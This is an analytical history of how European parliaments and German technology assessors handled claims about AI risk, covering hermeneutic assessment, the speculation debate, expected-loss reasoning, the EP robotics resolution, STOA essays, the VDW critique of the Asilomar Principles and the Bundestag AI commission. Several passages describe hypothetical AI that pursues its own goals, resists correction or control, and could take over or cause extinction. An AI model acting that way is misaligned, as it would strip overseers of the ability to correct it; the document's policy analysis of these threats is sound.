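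In *Von Zukunftsvisionen zum Vision Assessment* ("From visions of the future to vision assessment"), Heil, Frey and colleagues recall that many nanotechnology visions were too vague and futuristic to check against available knowledge. They also report that the idea of self-copying nanorobots influenced the debate, and through it funding decisions, without participants having to believe in it literally. Assessors therefore turned from the effects of a technology to the debate about it and the effects of that debate. Heil and colleagues include AI among the visionary technologies they discuss. They still consider it indispensable to check whether a vision is realistic, but say that this does not show how the vision influences society.

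### Hermeneutic technology assessment

Grunwald went furthest in this direction, with hermeneutic technology assessment. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, which scholars first developed for difficult texts such as the Bible. Grunwald argues, like Augustine, that the future exists only in people's present expectations, so a picture of 2050 drawn in 2010 consists of the knowledge, hopes and fears of 2010. When nobody has reliable knowledge of what a technology will do, assessors can still interpret such pictures to learn why people connect the technology with those hopes and fears. Grunwald presents this as an extension of the older kind of assessment, which tries to work out a technology's consequences.

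A similar view entered official advice when acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, argued in *Technology Futures* that no technology future is objective and that advisers should disclose the values and interests behind the futures they present.

This works well for promises but is less useful for warnings. A minister deciding whether to fund nanotechnology gains a lot from knowing that the assembler is partly a fundraising device. But if someone claims that a new kind of machine may kill everyone, a parliament needs to know above all whether the claim is true, and an account of the cultural roots of the fear will not settle that.

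Grunwald does leave room for warnings. He cites Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which described a world whose birds had died from pesticides and helped bring about the ban that kept this from happening. He thinks people should read such extrapolations as alarms about the present. But Carson could point to birds that were already dying. Häfele had shown in 1974 that no such observations would be available for some dangers, and interpretation cannot supply them.

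Critics of the method within the field include Karafyllis (2009), who questioned in *Facts or fiction?* whether it suits technology assessment at all, on both methodological and ethical grounds. Grunwald and colleagues nevertheless list it among the ways assessors now provide early warning, which is odd because the method in its hermeneutic form yields almost no information about what will happen.

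### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Grunwald wanted to interpret far-fetched futures, while Nordmann wanted ethicists to stop discussing them as if they were on their way. In *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), he identified this mistake throughout the debate on enhancement and called the result speculative ethics.

Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. It is sound to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is a kind of murder. Nordmann found that the debate reduces this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon deliver immortality is an accomplice to murder. Nobody has shown that the treatment is possible, yet the hypothetical question has become a duty to support the research today.

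Nordmann described several ways in which this happens. One is to extend a curve. In 2002 paralysed patients with brain implants could send two bits a minute to a computer, and by 2006 they could send forty. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, communication at this rate of progress might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another is to blur a difference, as when the bioethicist Arthur Caplan put plumbing and agriculture in the same line as the re-engineering of human beings. A third is to shift the burden of proof. Nordmann's example was Bostrom's 2006 claim that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the alternative too. Nordmann compared this to the argument that schools should teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

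He had three objections to such reasoning. First, it encourages credulity in the name of foresight. Second, it wastes ethical concern, which is scarce, on incredible futures while real developments go unexamined. He thought ethicists should look at deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods, before they worried about machines that read thoughts. Third, people who imagine a radically altered human being lose the standpoint from which to judge whether the change is good.

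Nordmann did not object to thinking ahead. He contrasted enhancement with global warming, where publics and politicians first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. He also recommended vision assessment, because it treats a vision as a claim somebody is making now.

Later developments have weakened some of his examples. In 2023 a Stanford team used brain implants to let a woman who had lost her speech to a nerve disease communicate at 62 words a minute, more than a third of normal speed. The curve he distrusted was a few years early, but it was a far better guide than his scepticism. The implants detect her attempts to move her mouth, so his distinction between detecting such attempts and reading thoughts still stands. Some of the world's richest companies now openly aim to build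 human-level AI before 2050, which he called incredible.

Nordmann said that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging the scenario itself, for instance by checking whether it is used to justify currently funded research. Human-level AI barely passed this test in 2007 but passes it easily now, so anyone who follows Nordmann consistently would have to examine it.

### The replies

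The most direct reply came in 2008 from Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She argued that worrying about speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should work where they can protect or create the most value, whether the issue is current or remote. In her view, if they avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would advance without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She added that if an outcome is bad enough, weighing costs against benefits can justify preparing for it even when it is very unlikely.

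In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered a similar argument, that advanced nanotechnology might be remote but would be disruptive enough to merit attention. They replied that this argument ignores opportunity costs, because time spent on a remote scenario can't be spent on something else. They also feared that worries about the most futuristic visions would reflect badly on ordinary research. They asked for "reality checks" and complained that hardly anyone had a reason to carry them out or to hold people to their claims.

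Grunwald answered in 2010 that ignoring visions is a mistake, since even baseless ones affect funding and public expectations. But he conceded that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies only if someone clarifies what kind of knowledge it rests on, and that reflecting on it is never applied ethics, which tells people what to do. He called such reflection "explorative philosophy", which covers interpretation, the study of what human beings are and the theory of knowledge.

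In *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, Michelfelder asked whether speculation might benefit ethicists of new technology. In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, Racine, Martin Rubio and colleagues (2014) examined the same question for drugs that healthy people take to think better.

Nordmann's account of the vanishing "if" holds up best. People who write about the dangers of AI make the same mistake when they argue for a premise and later treat it as a fact. Nordmann is also right that attention is scarce, but this does not automatically favour present problems. As Roache argued, how much attention a remote danger deserves depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be.

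His argument about the missing standpoint works for enhancement, since altered people might have different values, but it fails for extinction, which present values are enough to judge. Grunwald is right to reply that visions have effects, but this gives assessors a reason to study the people who warn of a catastrophe and little guidance on when to study the catastrophe itself. His division between exploration and applied ethics makes this worse, because it leaves exploratory visions to philosophers and gives a parliament nothing to act on.

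### Eight billion lives and an unknown number

Researchers on existential risk usually assess remote dangers by calculating an expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the damage. If a technology has a one in a million chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths, about as many as occur on German roads in three years. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, close to the population of Germany.

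Counting future generations greatly increases the estimated value of preventing extinction. In 2013 Bostrom took ten million billion future lives as a conservative figure, which would make reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point worth 100 million lives. On this reasoning, almost any other use of public money looks trivial by comparison.

The case for acting on such sums does not depend on Bostrom's figure or on an exact probability. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. A government that does nothing about a danger has in effect estimated that the expected loss is small. It is often enough to know whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a programme costs ten billion euros and would cut the risk by a tenth, and a life is valued at one million euros, which is low by the standards of rich countries. Eight billion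 lives are then worth 8,000 trillion euros, and the programme pays for itself if the original risk is greater than about one in 80,000. Someone who opposes it has to be confident that the risk is smaller than that, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

The opposing case is that the probability in the calculation only expresses somebody's degree of conviction. There are no past extinctions caused by machines to count, and nobody can test the parts separately, as Häfele's colleagues could test valves. Published guesses about AI range from far below one per cent to above ninety. Multiplying any of them by eight billion gives a result that looks like a measurement but is no better founded than the guess.

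The method also rewards exaggeration, since anyone can make a tiny probability outweigh everything else by imagining a larger loss. Bostrom himself illustrated this problem in a 2009 story about an unarmed mugger who talks the philosopher Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. The threshold of one in 80,000 also depends on assuming that the programme cuts the risk by a tenth. If the programme might just as easily raise the risk, for instance by handing the technology to less careful developers, its expected benefit could be zero or negative at any probability.

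These objections are very strong when the probability is one in a million and the case rests entirely on the size of the stake, but much weaker when the probability is one in a hundred. Ordinary safety rules would forbid a one per cent chance of killing everyone, without any appeal to Bostrom's future generations or even Jonas's absolute prohibition. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the evidence for a particular danger puts its probability in the range of whole percentages, and refusing to multiply probability by stake does not answer that.

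Grunwald developed his grading of ingredients for a different purpose, but it could help assess the argument that AI could cause human extinction. An assessor could class the commercial interest in systems that pursue goals as present knowledge, further growth in their abilities as an estimate that current knowledge supports, and a successful takeover as, for now, a supposition. The assessor could publish this without giving a probability, and researchers would know which premises to test.

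## Superintelligence reaches European parliaments, 2014 to 2018

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in English in the summer of 2014 and in German before the end of the year. Over the next months, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly warned about AI. Most of the European documents on the subject from these years mention them, and they probably did more than the book to bring the issue to politicians' attention.

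### The foundation paper of 2015

An early German paper on the subject, *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* ("Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks"; Mannino, Althaus et al. 2015), came from outside the parliaments and their assessment offices. The Effective Altruism Foundation published it in November 2015. The foundation belongs to a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. Four of the six authors worked for the foundation, and the best known of the others was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz.

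They sorted the risks by date. For the present, they discussed lending software that discriminates without anyone having programmed it to, and the American stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms drove some shares down by more than 90 per cent within minutes. The shares recovered, but they doubted that a military system would recover as easily. For the next ten to twenty years, they expected mass unemployment. They thought it plausible that later in the century machines would surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass chimpanzees, and warned that such machines would not necessarily share human goals.

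Mannino and colleagues argued, much as Bostrom had, that a very large possible loss deserves attention even if it is unlikely. They did not want to ban risky research, because they thought the research would move to countries with lower safety standards. They proposed funding for safety research, international collaboration modeled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and ethics committees for any project likely to produce a machine that can suffer.

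The paper covered discrimination, jobs and extinction in seventeen pages, which suggests that the subject itself did not force people to choose between the two framings. Parliaments took little visible notice of it. Assessment offices mostly work on what members ask for, and no member had asked for this. The Austrian assessors who wrote about existential risk in 2018 did not cite the paper, and neither did the European Parliament's editor who introduced a debate on AI that year. Its clearest route into politics was through Metzinger, who took two of its concerns to Brussels himself.

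### The recital on human survival

Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Her draft of May 2016, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dealt mostly with who should pay when a robot causes damage. In recital I, one of the opening clauses that give the reasons for the resolution, Delvaux warned that AI might overtake the human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare for this, it could challenge their ability to control what they had made, and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

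The committee asked Nathalie Nevejans, a French specialist in the law of robotics, for advice. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) traced the Western fear of robots to the Golem and other old stories, and contrasted it with Japan, where the comic-book robot Astro Boy had taught people to like robots. Tracing the fear to its cultural sources is close to what Grunwald's interpretive method would recommend. But she added that the fear was no longer confined to myth, citing Gates, Hawking and Musk as well as Bill Joy's warning about self-copying machines, and thought the point about keeping control worth repeating. She suggested that a European agency could identify and regulate research that might endanger humanity. She also advised against using the term "smart robot" in legislation because it might frighten the public.

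In October 2016 committee members proposed five changes to recital I, which the European Parliament printed without any reasons attached:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas (later Estonia's prime minister) and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete it.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the few decades and struck out everything about control and survival. In the English version this left the sentence hanging on the words "in a manner".
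- Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria kept the warning but moved the loss of control to "some future point".
- Notis Marias of Greece wanted AI to surpass people only "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective" and kept the warning about survival.

The committee combined Delvaux's later date with Voss's cut to the recital. The shortened recital appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee tabled in January. The full Parliament adopted the recital unchanged on 16 February in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It mentions only a possibility that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" "in the long-term". Nordmann had complained that writers on new technology lose the "if" and keep the "then". The committee did the opposite, keeping the possibility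 that AI could surpass people but removing the explanation of why that would matter.

Other passages changed in the opposite direction, and members were apparently willing to ask for safeguards against a danger they would not mention. Delvaux had asked the European Commission for research programmes with short-term checks on their results, to understand the "real risks". Parliament asked instead for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". It invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. It also added a paragraph on the need "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times".

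The most likely reason for the cut is concern for industry. Delvaux had told legislators to consider all the implications of AI, and the adopted text adds "without stifling innovation", which a later recital repeats. A more respectable reason is that the resolution was about civil liability, and nobody would be left to claim compensation for extinction. Delvaux's first version now looks more accurate on the date than her second.

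Parliament passed the resolution by a large majority, though sources differ on the count. The news site EU Reporter (2017) gave it as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138 with 20. The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to explain any refusal. Most of the public argument was about another passage, in which Parliament asked the Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. Nevejans had rejected that idea as science fiction.

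### The French report

A month after the vote in Strasbourg, the French parliament's assessment office, OPECST, published its first large report on AI. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence") was written by Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator. They meant to correct both inflated hopes and inflated fears, and they discussed transhumanism and the "singularity", the idea that self-improving machines would soon surpass people. Their fifteen proposals included a charter for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a national institute for the ethics of AI, and a warning against overly strict legal constraints on researchers. They also asked for vigilance towards spectacular and alarmist uses of the term AI.

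This aim resembles the hope of the Bundestag's research committee in 1989 that technology assessment would reduce irrational attitudes. It is reasonable for a parliament, whose members have to vote on a technology that many of them know from films. But the word "demystify" assumes that the alarming claims are myths. Some were, but a few rested on an argument about goals that had nothing to do with films, and demystifying that argument requires identifying which step fails.

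### Four essays on whether to fear AI

STOA, the European Parliament's own assessment body, held an event in Brussels on 19 October 2017 on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal on its panel, had asked for it. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker lectured on how much human life has improved, and four speakers replied. Their essays appeared in March 2018 in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), which Parliament also issued in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). Philip Boucher, who edited it for STOA, left the four free to write as they chose. British parliamentary committees took up the same subject in 2016 and 2018.

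Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was the most dismissive. At the workshop, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), he said that AI would never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity. His essay supports this with three "laws":

1. Intelligence grows only under pressure. A program that reads number plates will never learn anything else unless somebody sets it harder problems and rewards success.
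2. Intelligence needs the right structure. More computing power does not help by itself, because each kind of problem needs its own design. Bentley cited a theorem that no algorithm beats all others on all problems.
3. Intelligence needs exhaustive testing. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values has ten cases to get right. With a hundred such features it has 10 to the power of 100, so testing takes ever longer and slows progress down.

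Bentley's first law is sound but offers little reassurance, since companies routinely set their systems harder problems and reward success. The second looked stronger in 2018 than it does now. Bentley wrote that no single method could handle speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game and control a robot, but in 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, one network that chatted, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The theorem he cited concerns performance across all conceivable problems, most of which are random noise that nobody needs to solve. The third law overlooks that evolution produced people without testing every case either, since the observable universe contains far fewer than 10 to the power of 100 atoms. If nobody can test a powerful system fully, that is also a reason to worry about the firms that will release it anyway.

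Bentley added that a superintelligent AI would not want to harm anyone, because people would shape it to suit them, as they have shaped cats and dogs. But people could breed dogs because they were more intelligent than dogs, and a superintelligence would be more intelligent than people. He was more convincing on the safety of existing products. Much as a German technology assessor would have, he asked where the road tests for driverless cars were, along with the new driving tests for their owners and the signal to tell pedestrians that a car had detected them.

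Miles Brundage, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and later at OpenAI, argued for conditional optimism about AI. He wrote that developers must first solve the control problem, ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals people want without causing harm or resisting control. Governments must prevent a race in which developers neglect safety, and must keep wealth and power from concentrating in too few hands. If these conditions were met, AI could speed up science and many other tasks, monitor arms control treaties that fail today because nobody can check them, and free people from work they dislike. Brundage admitted that the same surveillance could support a lasting dictatorship and that nobody could be certain humanity would survive to enjoy the benefits. His essay leaves open whether to fear AI, but it explains well why the people most worried about AI often don't want to stop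 it.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms, because he considered both optimism and pessimism biases. He later accepted one version of it, in which people judge the uncertainties soberly and act as if a good future may depend on what they do now. In the note *Three papers on AI futurology*, Häggström (2017) described the essay as the easiest of three he had finished on the subject in six months. The essay restates Bostrom's argument about goals, self-preservation and resources.

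Häggström also answered Pinker, who feared that people already worried about nuclear war and the climate might give up on the future if they heard of a third catastrophe. Häggström replied that if the danger from AI is not real, people should stop talking about it for that reason alone, but if it is real, Pinker is advising them to ignore something that might kill everybody. The reply is effective, and it also applies to the French worry about alarmism. Its weakness is that nobody knows whether the danger is real, and a false alarm does harm. But that harm would have to be very large to justify silence about a danger with a probability of even one per cent.

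Metzinger wanted to move the debate into political institutions, and proposed a charter on AI, first for Europe and then for the world. He feared a race to the bottom, in which companies move their research to countries with lax safety rules much as they move profits to tax havens. He had made the same point in the foundation paper to argue against a ban, but here he used it to argue for binding rules that apply everywhere. He also called for a European ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons, and for funding to study how AI would affect social cohesion.

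Metzinger's most unusual demand was a ban on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argued that a machine that experiences bad states as its own would suffer, and because software can be copied, one mistake could multiply suffering enormously. The ban was a precaution to protect the machines themselves. It would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for consciousness, so a regulator could not tell which projects to stop. According to the Centre for Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge, Metzinger also urged people to distinguish between AI's near-term and long-term risks. He considered superhuman intelligence by 2070 less certain than mass unemployment by 2030, and thought governments should deal with both, but differently. His fifteen recommendations also reached German readers in a policy paper from the private foundation Stiftung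 Mercator (2018).

Parliament's staff and politicians leaned towards Bentley's view. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat warned against legislating on problems that do not exist, and cited the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on humanity as an example of exaggerated fear. None of the other three essayists had said it was inevitable. Her summary of Häggström's essay mentioned only an estimate he quoted of the economic value AI would add. The news site Science Business reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, told STOA in November 2017 that thinking machines were no threat to human existence and complained of hysterical media.

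A year after the essays, in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, Boucher (2019) contrasted existing tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme implications "centuries from now", which he called speculative and unlikely. He thought all kinds of AI worth discussing, but self-replicating robots were a poor example, because they came from the nanotechnology debate and are not needed for the argument about goals. In the essays Boucher had edited, Bentley mocked a survey in which AI researchers put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years.

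### The Austrian note

The Austrian parliament buys its technology assessment from two research bodies, the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences and the Austrian Institute of Technology. They supply short notes on topics that members may need to watch. One of these notes, the Austrian Parliament's *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence"), raised existential risk from AI by name in May 2018, apparently without a scandal or hearing to prompt it.

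The note is barely two pages long. It starts with AI's victories at Go and poker, then lists three open questions: what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, what they will want, and what this will do to people and society. The assessors attributed this unpredictability to deep learning, in which a system forms its own concepts from huge amounts of data. They wrote that within a few years such systems could learn so fast and become so complex that individual and political control would seem impossible. The systems might also build models of the world quite unlike human ones and act on them unexpectedly.

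The second question is the important one, because the argument about extinction depends on what a capable machine would be trying to do, but the assessors did not answer it. They did not define existential risk, mention extinction, cite Bostrom or the foundation paper, or recommend anything. A member of parliament who read the note would have learnt that something might get out of hand, but not how, or whom to ask about it. When the assessors updated the note in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, its newest example of what AI could do was still a poker program from 2017.

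### The Asilomar Principles and their German critics

The Anglophone side set out its own programme in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, brought more than a hundred researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars to Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, which thousands of people, including Hawking and Musk, then signed. Most of the principles cover safety, privacy, transparency, shared benefits and human control, and would have suited any European ethics committee. The last five concern the long term. They call for researchers to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI and for strict safety measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. They also call for any superintelligence to serve all of humanity, and for people to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to "their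 expected impact".

The most substantial German reply came from the Federation of German Scientists (VDW). Its history goes back to 1957, when eighteen physicists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared in Göttingen that they would have no part in building nuclear weapons for West Germany. In June 2018 a VDW team with the name "Technology Assessment of Digitisation" published its *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. The team, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), did not think the Californians had exaggerated. They thought the principles far too weak for the danger. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

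1. Strong AI, meaning a system that can learn anything and develop itself further, is probable, though nobody can say when it will come.
2. It will grow gradually out of today's AI, in places with enough data, money and power. Its owners may keep the results secret, so society will find it hard to exercise control.
3. It could harm humanity on purpose, if somebody builds it as a weapon. It could also develop goals of its own, or destroy people as a side effect of a goal they gave it.
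4. At some point people will no longer be able to follow how it improves itself, and will then be unable to correct it.
5. All the necessary safeguards must therefore be in place before strong AI exists.

They borrowed an example from Hawking to illustrate the side effect. Responsible people planning a dam carry out thorough environmental and social assessments, move the mammals and the birds' nests, and pay the residents who have to leave, but nobody thinks of the 50,000 ant colonies at the bottom of the valley. The example bears directly on technology assessment, because the planners overlooked the ants even though they had done an assessment.

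The first four steps are close to Bostrom's argument, but the conclusion comes from Hans Jonas, whom Bartosch and colleagues named as their philosophical reference. The Asilomar signatories weighed a risk by its expected impact, which allows a small remaining chance of disaster if the gains are large. Bartosch and colleagues wanted safeguards that rule out danger "in any form, at any time, under any circumstances". They argued that governments already accept the need for unconditional prevention in nuclear strategy and climate policy. The nuclear comparison weakens their case, because deterrence depends on each side's ability to destroy the other, and governments have lived for decades with a risk of annihilation that they could have reduced by giving up the weapons.

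Their evidence is also weakest for the claim they most need to support, that strong AI is probable. They inferred it from the exponential growth of AI research, but fast growth does not show where a field will end up. They did report the opposing view that strong AI was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and a survey co-written by Bostrom in which the typical expert gave 2040 as the realistic date.

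Bartosch and colleagues asked better questions about power. They asked who decides what counts as "beneficial" when a technology affects people who never chose to use it. They pointed out that the programme committee at Asilomar had a professional interest in AI, and doubted that researchers could cooperate as freely as the principles assume while companies and defence ministries set their goals. Vision assessors also ask who gains from a vision of the future, but they usually use the answers to deflate it. Bartosch and colleagues took the danger seriously and concluded that voluntary principles from interested parties would not contain it.

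They could follow Jonas without giving up all AI, since their absolute rule concerned only strong AI. That makes it easier to follow than a rule against every risky technology. But they also held that today's AI turns into strong AI by continuous steps, so a legislator applying their rule would have to decide at which step it takes effect.

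## The Bundestag's inquiries into AI, 2018 to 2026

The Bundestag set up an inquiry commission on AI in June 2018, the same month the Federation of German Scientists responded to the Asilomar Principles. The commission's nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts met 94 times, in full session or in smaller groups. On 28 October 2020 they submitted a report of about 800 pages (Bundestag paper 19/23700). In the English summary (Bundestag, 2020), the commission expected AI to change people's lives far more drastically than before, and added, "It is neither possible nor would it make sense to halt this change." It therefore asked how Germany and Europe could shape the change.

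### Six fields of use

The commission divided its work among six project groups: one each on business, government, health, mobility and the media, and one on work, education and research. Each group described how its field already used AI, named the difficulties and drafted recommendations. The members then wrote a general report on the subjects that cut across the fields, with chapters on data, risk, law, ethics, society, the environment and research.

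This procedure was very good at finding some risks. The group on work was bound to notice that a program for sorting job applications can disadvantage women, and the group on government was bound to notice that a program for checking benefit claims can disadvantage immigrants. The general report therefore covered discrimination.

The report had no similar way to cover dangers that arise before anyone uses a system. If a general-purpose system resists correction during testing, for example, the problem starts in the company's laboratory, before the system affects any patients, passengers or newspaper readers. The business group did study companies, but it sorted them into start-ups, medium-sized firms and corporations and asked what each could do with AI.

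The division into groups made strong AI easy to miss but did not rule it out. Autonomous weapons came up in the group on government, which dealt with national security. Its members agreed that governments should outlaw such weapons internationally but disagreed on whether negotiations should aim at a formal ban. In its final summary, the commission asked the government to work for a worldwide ban by a path that as many states as possible could join. When Covid-19 arrived halfway through the work, the commission added an unplanned chapter on what AI could do to contain a pandemic. It could have added one on strong AI in the same way. The members excluded that subject when they described what they meant by AI.

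### Why the commission studied only weak AI

The commission deliberately did not define AI, because it found the term emotionally charged and likely to provoke exaggerated hopes and fears. It worked mainly on learning systems, which use data to adjust how they function. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democratic member of parliament who sat on the commission, reprinted the key passages word for word for trade unionists. The commission stated that no existing AI system came even close to human abilities (p. 50). It reported that scientists disagree about how close such systems can ever come, and that most considered reaching human abilities "very unlikely" in the short or medium term (translated). It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI systems that were already in use or could realistically be used within the next few years.

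The factual claims were defensible in October 2020, although a few months earlier OpenAI had presented GPT-3, which could write essays and simple programs without special training for either. The weak point is the word "therefore", because the conclusion follows only if a danger has to be near before a parliament needs to spend time on it. That is a sensible rule for most technologies, since a later Bundestag can set up another commission when the danger is closer. The rule fails if the safeguards have to exist before the technology does, which is what the Federation of German Scientists had argued in the summer when the commission began.

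The commission also reported that the experts disagreed. The nuclear commission of 1980 had described several energy paths side by side. The AI commission could likewise have used ten of its report's 800 pages to describe what Germany would need if strong AI came in 2030, in 2050 or never.

The commission could reasonably leave superintelligence for later, because few German companies used AI and members had to explain to medium-sized machine builders what a learning system was. In a study for the economics ministry, only five per cent of companies reported using AI, and three quarters of those surveyed considered it irrelevant to them. The work group's interim summary, *Projektgruppe KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung* (2020), gives six per cent for 2020.

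The business group did, however, write a description of the year 2030 in the past tense. In it, training programmes had met Germany's need for skilled workers, the country was proud of two "moonshot" projects, and the gap between rich and poor had narrowed. People had "demystified" AI and regarded it as intelligent software that took work off their hands. The group presented these as goals, not as a forecast, but nobody in 2020 knew whether AI would make incomes more equal. The group was willing to imagine an uncertain future when that future was pleasant and helped to justify public spending.

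In its chapter on ethics, the commission noted that AI systems had a reputation for being all-powerful and unfathomable. It attributed this to a lack of transparency and of information about the rules that bind the systems. It hoped that ethical principles would promote acceptance, which it considered necessary for prosperity. The commission also warned people not to expect too much from words like "learning" and "judging", as Horst Röpke had warned his fellow engineers around 1990. Like him, it concluded that AI is "ultimately just a tool".

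The first step of the argument about extinction is that this is false. The commission did not examine that step in its summary, and it had little reason to, since it had limited itself to weak systems.

### Control in a public office

The commission's method was at its best on smaller questions of control. One of them was whether a public authority may leave a decision to a learning system. Its reasoning went like this:

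1. Under the German constitution, anyone can challenge an act of the state in court.
2. Some decisions leave the official no choice, because the law fixes the result. Where a statute allows it, a machine may make these alone.
3. Other decisions involve discretion, and a court can review them only if it knows the reasons behind them.
4. Nobody can yet extract such reasons from a neural network. An old-fashioned expert system could supply them.
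5. Authorities therefore may not use learning systems to make discretionary decisions.

The commission then noticed that the law did not cover officials who make the decision personally but read a machine's recommendation first. If officials nearly always follow the recommendation, it in effect determines the decision, and using the machine may need its own legal basis. The commission did not know how often officials depart from such recommendations and asked for research to find out.

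People could lose control in this way, one office at a time, without any machine having goals of its own. This worry is separate from extinction but concerns the same safeguard, a person's ability to stop a system. In practice, the person may never use it, whether the system handles housing benefit or a power grid.

Lothar Schröder, who represented the service union ver.di on the commission, checked the report against his union's demands and gave each demand a red, yellow or green light. "AI must be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times" (translated) got a green light, as did the demand that machines must never give people orders. The union wanted to protect employees, but an AI safety researcher in California could also have endorsed its requirement for transparency and control. Whistleblower protection was among the few red lights. The interests of unions and safety researchers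 coincide here, because the employees of an AI company are likely to learn of a dangerous system before any authority does.

### Seventy-one dissenting opinions

Röspel wrote in the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a press release, that the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. They attached 71 dissenting opinions to the report and six replies to those. Three of the dissents concern the summary itself:

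- Eight Christian Democratic members of parliament and six experts objected to the chapter on data.
- The same eight and four of the experts objected to the chapter on people and society, in which the commission suggested taxing the AI-based services of large platforms.
- Two members from the Left Party and one expert objected to the chapter on business and work.

The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe KI und Wirtschaft* (2019), the interim summary of its project group on AI and business, records that a minority wanted the state to fund only AI that serves the common good.

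These disputes were about who gets the data, who pays and who profits. They followed the usual party lines, and the experts sided with the members of parliament. An inquiry commission is good at bringing out disagreements its members already have. In 2020 hardly any party in Europe had a position on strong AI, so no group had a reason to insist on a dissenting chapter about it.

### The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

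A year before the inquiry commission reported, a smaller body had proposed a way to grade the risks of AI. The federal government had appointed the Data Ethics Commission, sixteen experts from law, ethics, computer science and other fields, in 2018. In October 2019 it made 75 recommendations, including a European regulation for algorithmic systems. Its members graded a system by the harm it could do, taking into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. They arranged the grades in a pyramid with five levels and attached stricter duties to each:

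1. Little or no potential for harm. A drinks machine may keep a customer's money and deliver nothing. Ordinary law can deal with that, and the operator has no special duties.
2. Some potential for harm. A program may raise and lower a shop's prices with demand, for all customers alike. The operator should be open about how the system works, and authorities should be able to check it afterwards.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm. A program that sets a separate price for each customer can charge some groups more without anyone noticing. Authorities may need to approve such a system before anyone uses it.
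4. Serious potential for harm. A credit agency with a near monopoly can shut people out of loans. It should disclose which factors its scores depend on and how heavily each counts, and supervisors should be able to watch the system continuously.
5. Unacceptable potential for harm. The usual example is a weapon that selects and kills people on its own. The state should ban such systems completely or in part.

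This scheme can cover catastrophes. Its grades combine likelihood and severity, which makes them close to the expected loss that researchers on existential risk calculate. A system with even a modest chance of killing millions of people would belong in the highest grade.

Grading a system this way requires knowing what it is for. A drinks machine has one purpose, but a chatbot may recommend films, set prices and help to judge loan applications, so it would sit on several levels at once. According to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of experts' reactions, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg found the commission's report very successful but regretted its emphasis on the legal side. He thought it lacked computer scientists' knowledge of how varied algorithms are and how impossible it is to predict the ways people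 will use them. Three years later this looked like the main objection, and the EU eventually had to add separate rules for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act.

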